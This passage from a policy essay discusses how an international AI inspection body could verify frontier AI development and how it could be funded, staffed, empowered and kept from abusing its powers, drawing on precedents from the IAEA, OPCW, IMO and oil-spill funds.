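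### Private builders and a fast-changing hazard

Older inspectorates looked for weapons programmes run by governments, even when they visited private plants, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI and want to sell it. Companies also made the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but parties to the Montreal Protocol could regulate them without learning how a competitor's best product worked. An AI inspector might see methods that a rival company would pay billions of dollars for.

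Company secrecy can limit what outside inspectors report about AI development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had deep access and published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. A treaty body could similarly choose to report only whether a company had complied, as Coe and Vaynman suggest for weapons inspectors, but foreign governments are unlikely to trust its findings if the company chooses the inspectors.

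In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has committed the company to this step and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its compute among different kinds of work. This resembles the declarations that chemical companies make under the CWC, but no treaty requires it and no international inspector checks it.

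Governments also have military secrets to protect. Hatz describes a proposal for rival powers to threaten attacks on one another's AI infrastructure, to deter any of them from seeking dominance through AI. If governments took that idea seriously, a declaration of data centres would also be a list of targets. Declaring the largest sites would reveal little, because they are already visible from space. Admitting inspectors who could identify a site's weak points would be more dangerous, as it was for Iraq.

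AI also changes much faster than any hazard the older bodies deal with. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same throughout the IAEA's history. OPCW members first added chemicals to the CWC's lists in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. By contrast, AP (2026), citing an independent analysis, reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

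An AI treaty would therefore need limits that experts could change quickly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that a panel lower the compute limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but the procedure would also suit a milder treaty. It would be hard to run by consensus, however. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use technology.

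### Trials that could settle the question

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. According to Ansari, no published study gives the false-alarm rate when inspectors use power consumption to identify AI training. The best workload classifiers recognise AI training 95 per cent of the time when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to evade detection.

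Companies and governments could start with mock inspections in working data centres, as they did in chemical plants. One team would sometimes hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work, and another would look for it without being told when one was there. If the inspectors caught all of 30 hidden runs, they could be about 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten under the same conditions. The periods without a hidden run would show how often the inspectors raised false alarms, which could damage a treaty as much as missed violations.

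Another trial could test whether chip records are complete. Auditors would draw serial numbers at random from manufacturers' sales records and ask the owners to show them the chips within a few days. The share they could not find would give a much better estimate of how much hardware a new treaty would miss. Search teams could also look for data centres in a region where the government already had a full private list, to learn how small a data centre had to be before they began to miss it.

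To test whether inspection would enable espionage, engineers from a rival company could study everything the inspectors had taken away and try to work out the host's methods. If the engineers learned little and the inspectors found nearly all the hidden runs, governments would find it hard to keep refusing inspection on technical grounds. If inspectors kept failing after several years of serious work, the comparison with biology would become much stronger. The trials would have to be repeated as algorithms improved, perhaps every year.

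Trials among friendly countries would not show how inspection would work between rivals. The United States and China could run a trial together, using older chips and a model whose weights were already public, so that neither would risk much.

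## How an AI body could be funded, staffed and empowered

Even if trials showed that inspectors could check AI development, governments would still have to decide who pays them, whom to hire and where they may go. Each of the five explanations for weak treaty bodies suggests a different priority. People who blame the way members pay would start with the budget, and lawyers with access and voting rules. People who hold the political view think neither change will help unless the United States and China want the inspections. Supporters of the technical view would spend first on research into inspection methods, and defenders of small secretariats would ask how much of the work national institutes could do.

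### Who should pay

Treaty bodies usually divide their costs among members using the UN scale, as the IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC all do. Governments already accept it, and every member contributes something. But special terms for some members can last for decades. The IAEA is still phasing out its old discount on safeguards costs, and 32 states pay extra to make up the difference, according to the IAEA. An AI body would also need a budget separate from the UN's own. IISD's *Status Quo Untenable* reports that the UN Secretariat cut its posts by 21 per cent for 2026. An AI office inside the Secretariat could have lost staff regardless of its workload.

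The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, charges members mainly by the tonnage of the merchant ships they register. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) divides about 3 per cent of the cost equally among members, around a tenth according to their UN contributions, and most of the rest by tonnage. Members still cited this formula when they adopted IMO's *Results-Based Budget for the 2024-2025 Biennium* (2024).

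The IMO collected 99.10 per cent of its 2025 dues, one of the highest rates in the UN system, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*. The formula for setting dues may be part of the reason. Countries such as Panama and Liberia earn fees from the ships on their registers, so they can treat dues as a business expense. The United States often pays international bodies late, but its merchant fleet is fairly small, so it owes the IMO a modest share.

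For AI, the same formula would have the opposite effect. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, so if compute replaced tonnage, it would owe roughly two thirds of the budget. Countries that pay more could also gain more influence. Hemmings, a campaigner, complains in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that six countries register more than half of the world's tonnage but produce only 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Hemmings thinks that basing the IMO's funding and governance on tonnage hampers its work on climate change.

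Another option is to charge the inspected state. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that destroys chemical weapons to pay for both the destruction and its verification. Early on, members disputed what this covered, including what counted as an inspector's salary, according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali. The inspectorate also has to wait for money from the state it is inspecting, and in November 2025 OPCW members urged some states to pay overdue verification bills. The UN avoided this problem in Iraq by paying its inspectors from Iraqi oil revenue that it already controlled under sanctions, but no leading AI power would accept this. Charging the inspected state might suit only extra visits, such as a second inspection after a company fails the first.

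The funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills collect money directly from companies. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute, according to IOPC Funds (2025). Governments report each company's name and tonnage, but are liable for the contributions only if they volunteer to be. For 2025 the main fund charged GBP 8 million for running costs and smaller claims, or about half a penny per tonne. A company just above the threshold owes about GBP 830, and one that receives 10 million tonnes owes about GBP 55,000. The fund charged another GBP 26.5 million for three large spills.

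A levy on AI companies could also be very small. If they invested USD 500 billion a year, for example, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise USD 50 million. The same rate on a USD 30,000 chip would be USD 3. If chipmakers collected the levy with each sale, the payment records would also help inspectors trace the chips.

AI companies would have less reason to accept a levy than the oil industry does. The oil funds pay for damage that the industry might otherwise have to cover, whereas an AI inspectorate could stop a company's most profitable project. Governments may object too. In January 2025 a group of countries proposed charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Seven of those countries had about 58 per cent of the world fleet's tonnage under their flags, according to Shipping Australia (2025). That October, under American pressure, members of the International Maritime Organization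 voted to delay a decision on a compromise version by a year. An AI levy would fall mainly on American companies, so the American government would probably resist it at least as strongly.

An endowment would spare the body from bargaining over funding every year. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that helps to pay for seed collections, has one. If a body can safely spend 4 per cent of its capital each year, every EUR 1 million of annual spending needs an endowment of EUR 25 million. Governments that pay small dues late are unlikely to hand over such sums in advance. They would also lose a way to discipline the body if it performed badly.

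| Source of money | Precedent | Which view supports it | Which view doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-scale dues | IAEA, OPCW, BWC | Founding treaty: members must fund what they have agreed to | Payment: two late payers can stop the work |
| Dues by size of industry | IMO | Payment: the IMO collects nearly everything | Political: one country would pay for most of an AI body |
| Repayment by inspected states | Chemical weapons destruction | Technical: inspectors can itemise the cost of each visit | Payment: a reluctant host can withhold the money |
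| Levy on firms | Oil spill funds | Payment: national budget disputes matter less | Political: governments will protect their companies |
| Endowment | Crop Trust | Small secretariat: a modest office needs only modest capital | Political: donors give up their influence |

A mixture of UN-scale dues and a levy would probably work best. The dues could pay for the inspectors and the council, so that inspectors' wages did not depend on the companies they visit. The levy could pay for computing and for help to poorer members. A cap on each country's share of the levy would reduce dependence on American companies. One of the oil funds had such a cap until 2010. Japan received almost 32 per cent of the oil in 2005, but the fund limited Japanese contributors' share to 20 per cent and charged companies elsewhere the difference.

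### Protecting the budget

A founding treaty could make the budget rise automatically with an agreed price index, so governments that wanted a cut would have to win a vote for it. The IAEA's draft budget for 2026–2027 allowed for inflation of 3.8 per cent a year. Members removed the allowance, which cut the proposed budget by EUR 51.0 million over two years. The agency had identified savings of EUR 4.4 million for the same period. The European Union already raises its long-term spending limits by a fixed 2 per cent a year. Large contributors could fairly object that indexing weakens the pressure to save money, so members might review the budget's starting level every five years.

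The size of the reserve should depend on how much the largest members could fail to pay. On the UN scale, the United States and China would owe about two fifths of an AI body's budget. To keep working normally, the body would need a fifth of a year's spending in reserve if both paid six months late, and two fifths if neither paid for a year. The OPCW's target, little more than one month's spending, is much too low for a body that relies heavily on two countries. Members should fill the reserve before the body hires many inspectors, because the reserve will be hard to build up once payments fall behind.

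Penalties are less certain to work. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which coordinates nautical charts, charged interest on late dues, but its finance committee recommended abolishing the charge and crediting members with the interest they had paid, according to the IHO. Since 1991 the IMO has required candidates for its council to pay their dues or agree to a payment schedule. An AI body could go further and suspend a council member's vote after six months of arrears. The lawyers' view suggests including this rule in the founding treaty, because late payers would have little reason to accept it afterwards. But a great power might refuse to join on those terms.

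### An illustrative budget

The OPCW's 2026 budget allots EUR 33.2 million to verification, or about EUR 158,000 for each of its 210 planned industry inspections. This is an upper bound for a chemical inspection, because the verification budget also pays for other work. At EUR 158,000 each, 200 visits to data centres a year would cost an AI body about EUR 32 million.

The OPCW's plan for 2027 adds 31 inspections but increases the verification chapter by less than EUR 1 million, or about EUR 31,000 per extra inspection. This is only a rough guide, because other items in the chapter may have changed too. But it suggests that much of the cost is fixed, and that a body making 20 visits a year would pay far more per visit than one making 200.

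The IAEA's figures provide a second estimate. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the 2026 nuclear verification budget of EUR 171.4 million by that number gives about EUR 12,200 a day, including the laboratories and analysts who support the inspectors. Dividing the same budget by the more than 3,000 verification activities the IAEA reported in 2024 gives about EUR 57,000 per activity. At the daily rate, sending four people to a data centre for three days would cost about EUR 147,000, close to the OPCW figure, but sending six people for ten days would cost about EUR 730,000. An estimate for AI therefore depends heavily on how long a visit takes, which only trials can show.

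The body would also need engineers, and computers to test models and analyse records without risking a leak. The table includes 1,000 leading chips at about USD 30,000 each. Servers and buildings might double that cost, to USD 60 million. If the equipment lasts four years, that is USD 15 million a year before electricity and security.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre visits | 200 at EUR 158,000 | EUR 32 million |
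| Technical specialists | 100 at EUR 300,000, including pensions and offices | EUR 30 million |
| Secure computing | 1,000 leading chips, with electricity and security | EUR 20 million |
| Help for members | 17 per cent of the total, as at the IAEA | EUR 23 million |
| Council and administration | 22 per cent of the total, close to the IAEA's share | EUR 30 million |
| **Total** | | **EUR 135 million** |

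This budget is about 1.6 times the OPCW's and less than a third of the IAEA's regular budget. On the UN scale, the United States would owe about EUR 30 million a year. The levy of 0.01 per cent would cover roughly a third of the total, depending on the exchange rate, and an endowment would have to hold about EUR 3.4 billion. These sums are small for governments and the AI industry. This supports Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspectors cost little compared with what they inspect.

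Keeping two inspectors at each of the 20 largest data centres every day of the year would take 14,600 days in the field, slightly more than the IAEA's inspectors spent worldwide in 2023. Wasil and colleagues note that the first START treaty provided for a constant presence at some facilities and that New START did not, perhaps partly because of the expense. An AI body would probably have to use instruments for most of its continuous monitoring and send inspectors to check them.

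### Competing with AI companies for staff

An experienced specialist at a UN agency might take home between USD 100,000 and USD 200,000 a year, usually free of national income tax. Leading AI companies can pay senior researchers more than USD 1 million, much of it in shares. The illustrative budget's EUR 300,000 per specialist would not match that, especially since it also has to cover pensions and offices. But Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff on government pay, so some people will accept less for this work. An AI body would still benefit from a pay scale for engineers that is separate from the UN's, although other staff and finance ministries might resent it.

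The OPCW also normally limits professional staff to seven years of service, which stops them from making a career there and opens posts to people from more countries. Such a rule would force about 14 of every 100 specialists to leave in an average year. The OPCW's members acknowledged that the limit might hamper the secretariat's work, and let up to ten people stay for up to three more years (OPCW, 2023). They later let the Director-General rehire former staff for up to 20 posts, normally after at least three years away (OPCW, 2025). Together these exceptions cover about 6 per cent of the organisation's staff.

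An AI body could hire engineers on short contracts and offer investigators long careers. A time limit would do more harm among investigators, because it would force out people who remember what a company or a government said years earlier, as the OPCW's Syria specialists did. AI engineers' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they might not stay for seven years anyway.

Governments could also second staff to the body, lending it people while continuing to pay them. The IAEA's safeguards department already depends on extra money and in-kind support from members and other partners, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Secondment would give a new AI body immediate access to the staff of the national institutes. People who think a small secretariat can be enough would favour it, since the body could borrow experts as it needed them.

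Staff on loan may serve whoever pays them. In the 1990s the UN's inspectors in Iraq came largely on loan from governments, and their links with intelligence agencies damaged the mission's reputation. The UN employed the next mission's inspectors directly. For an AI body, borrowing staff from companies would be even riskier, because an engineer could learn a rival's methods in an afternoon.

Inspectors hired directly could still have conflicts of interest, so they should have to sell any shares in AI companies before they start, and wait a year or more before joining a company they have inspected. The body might have to pay them during that wait, or few good engineers would apply. Host countries could be allowed to object to a few individuals but not to reject whole groups. In 2023 Iran excluded several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors by using its right to refuse particular individuals.

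### Access and the power to stop an inspection

An AI body confined to declared data centres would have the same weakness the IAEA had in Iraq before 1991. The EU calls the Additional Protocol "indispensable" for giving credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. The lawyers would want an AI treaty to include similar access to undeclared sites from the start. A great power is more likely to accept this if the treaty limits how many such sites inspectors can visit each year and protects secrets unrelated to the treaty.

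The rules for stopping an inspection matter as much as the right to request one. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection would go ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members voted against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection would go ahead only if 30 of the 51 council members voted for it. The chemical rule would suit an AI body better, because hidden computing work could end long before diplomats had gathered enough votes to approve an inspection.

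A government could abuse rules like these to embarrass a rival or see inside its best laboratory. Managed access would help protect the laboratory's secrets, and the body's council could consider charging the accuser for an abusive request, as the OPCW's council can. The OPCW assigns staff to train for challenge inspections, although no member has requested one.

An AI treaty could make inspection requests less hostile by giving each member a yearly quota of inspections that it can use without stating a suspicion. The United States and Russia used almost their full quotas under New START, where inspections were routine and did not imply an accusation of cheating. Governments might use even a small quota more often than a powerful inspection right that they are reluctant to invoke.

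For other decisions, an AI body could adapt the Montreal Protocol's double majority of developing and developed countries. It could require a majority of the states with frontier AI companies and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If five states counted, three could outvote the other two.

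On the political view, the United States and China would each insist on some kind of veto. That veto would do the least damage if it covered only new obligations. A veto over the annual budget or individual inspections would let either country block work it had already agreed to.

### Updating the rules without a new treaty

Some treaties let members change technical details more easily than the main obligations. One "no" vote can defeat an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Article XV* lets members change the convention's lists of chemicals by a simpler procedure. The test-ban treaty has a similar procedure for certain technical and administrative matters, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

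The procedure for changing the chemical lists can work even when relations between members are bad. In November 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning, members adopted one change proposed by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and another proposed by Russia, China Daily reported. But that process would be slow for AI. The three countries had submitted their proposal 13 months earlier, in October 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given AI ability by two thirds a year, the compute needed would fall by about 70 per cent in 13 months.

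An AI treaty could let a scientific committee propose a new compute limit that would take effect after 30 days unless two thirds of the council objected. This would shift the advantage from governments that want delay to those that want the limit to keep up with the technology. But a compute limit is more than a technical matter, because it determines which companies need permission to train a model. Members would probably want to restrict how far the committee could move it in a year without a vote. They would also have to state in the treaty that the limit counts as a technical detail, or opponents would argue, as some did at the OPCW in 2018, that only an amendment could change it.

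### What countries without frontier AI would gain

Most countries have no advanced AI company for inspectors to visit, but an AI body would want their dues and would need to know about any large data centres on their territory. Wasil and colleagues suggest attracting these countries by sharing AI's benefits with them, as the IAEA shares those of nuclear technology. The proposed Global Fund for AI could serve this purpose if it gave money only to countries that declared their data centres and admitted inspectors.

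The help would have to be useful without making dangerous work easier. Access to models through a monitored service is safer than delivering chips or model weights because the provider can withdraw it, but recipients might see it as dependence for the same reason. Training, local language data and computing time for universities would create fewer problems. Members without frontier companies could also receive the inspectorate's test results and learn about systems their hospitals and banks already use.

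If the political view is right, such help would win votes and goodwill but would not persuade the leading powers to open their data centres. The USD 3 billion target for the Global Fund is nearly twenty times the illustrative inspection budget. A body that combined aid and inspections could therefore become mainly an aid organisation unless its members protected the money for inspectors.

### A strong body with few members or a weak one with many

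The United States and China could create a strict inspection system between themselves and invite others later. The two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's large-scale AI computing power. Suppose their system detected 80 per cent of violations on their territory, while a worldwide body with weak powers detected 20 per cent everywhere. If violations occurred in proportion to computing power, their system would detect about 72 per cent of all violations worldwide. It would detect more than the worldwide body until its members' share of computing power fell below a quarter.

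That calculation favours the strong body too much, because a company could avoid inspection by building its data centre in a country outside the system. Shipping companies already register vessels in countries where they do little other business, partly for lower costs and lighter rules. A system with few members would therefore need to control exports of advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries not bound by its rules. Because few companies make these chips, the controls would be easier to enforce for some years.

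Broad membership has other advantages. Countries that helped write the rules are more likely to report suspicious purchases and accept the inspectors' findings. A system run by two rivals could collapse as New START did, with no other members to keep the staff and records together. But a worldwide negotiation could give dozens of governments the chance to weaken the inspections before they began.

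Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that demanding treaties need strong enforcement, also argued for starting with committed members and admitting others gradually. For AI, the founders could offer two levels of membership. Every country could join the assembly, send declarations and receive help. Countries with large data centres would also have to accept inspections before they could buy the most advanced chips. The founders should open the stricter level to any country that meets the conditions, because if it were permanently limited to powerful countries, the rest would have a good reason to stay out of the body.

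### The risk of too much power

An effective inspectorate's files might show where every large data centre is, what each company is building and how its security works. Spies and criminals would have good reason to steal these files, and a single leak could end governments' cooperation. The body should therefore analyse sensitive records on the host's premises where possible and avoid holding copies of model weights, even though this would cost more and make some checks slower.

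The body's powers could also make it dangerous. If it could license every large training run or switch off chips remotely, whoever controlled it could decide which countries and companies had advanced AI. A hacker who took over the off-switch could disable hospitals and power networks along with the laboratories. The IAEA has no such authority. It reports its findings, and governments or the Security Council decide what to do. This often makes enforcement weak, as in Syria and Iran, but it also limits the harm a mistaken or corrupt inspectorate can do.

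Companies might try to capture the body by supplying its experts and helping to write its tests. The largest could support expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. A compulsory levy would give companies less influence than gifts, since they could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome finding. Publishing the inspectors' methods and letting outside researchers challenge them would also make capture harder, although some details would have to stay secret to prevent cheating.

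Great powers could also capture the body. The United States and China might agree on limits that preserve their lead and then use the inspectors mainly to hold other countries back. Those countries would recognise this pattern from the nuclear treaty, which left the arsenals of five states outside the inspection system. The clearest protection is to apply the same compute limits and access rules to every member, as the chemical convention does with its rules on chemicals, and to let companies and governments appeal to an independent tribunal.

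An expiry date could guard against a body that outlived its purpose or abused its powers. But if renewal required consensus, any one member could close the body by refusing to agree. The BWC's support unit faces this threat at each Review Conference. A safer rule would keep the body running unless two thirds of its members, including a majority of those without frontier AI companies, voted to close it.
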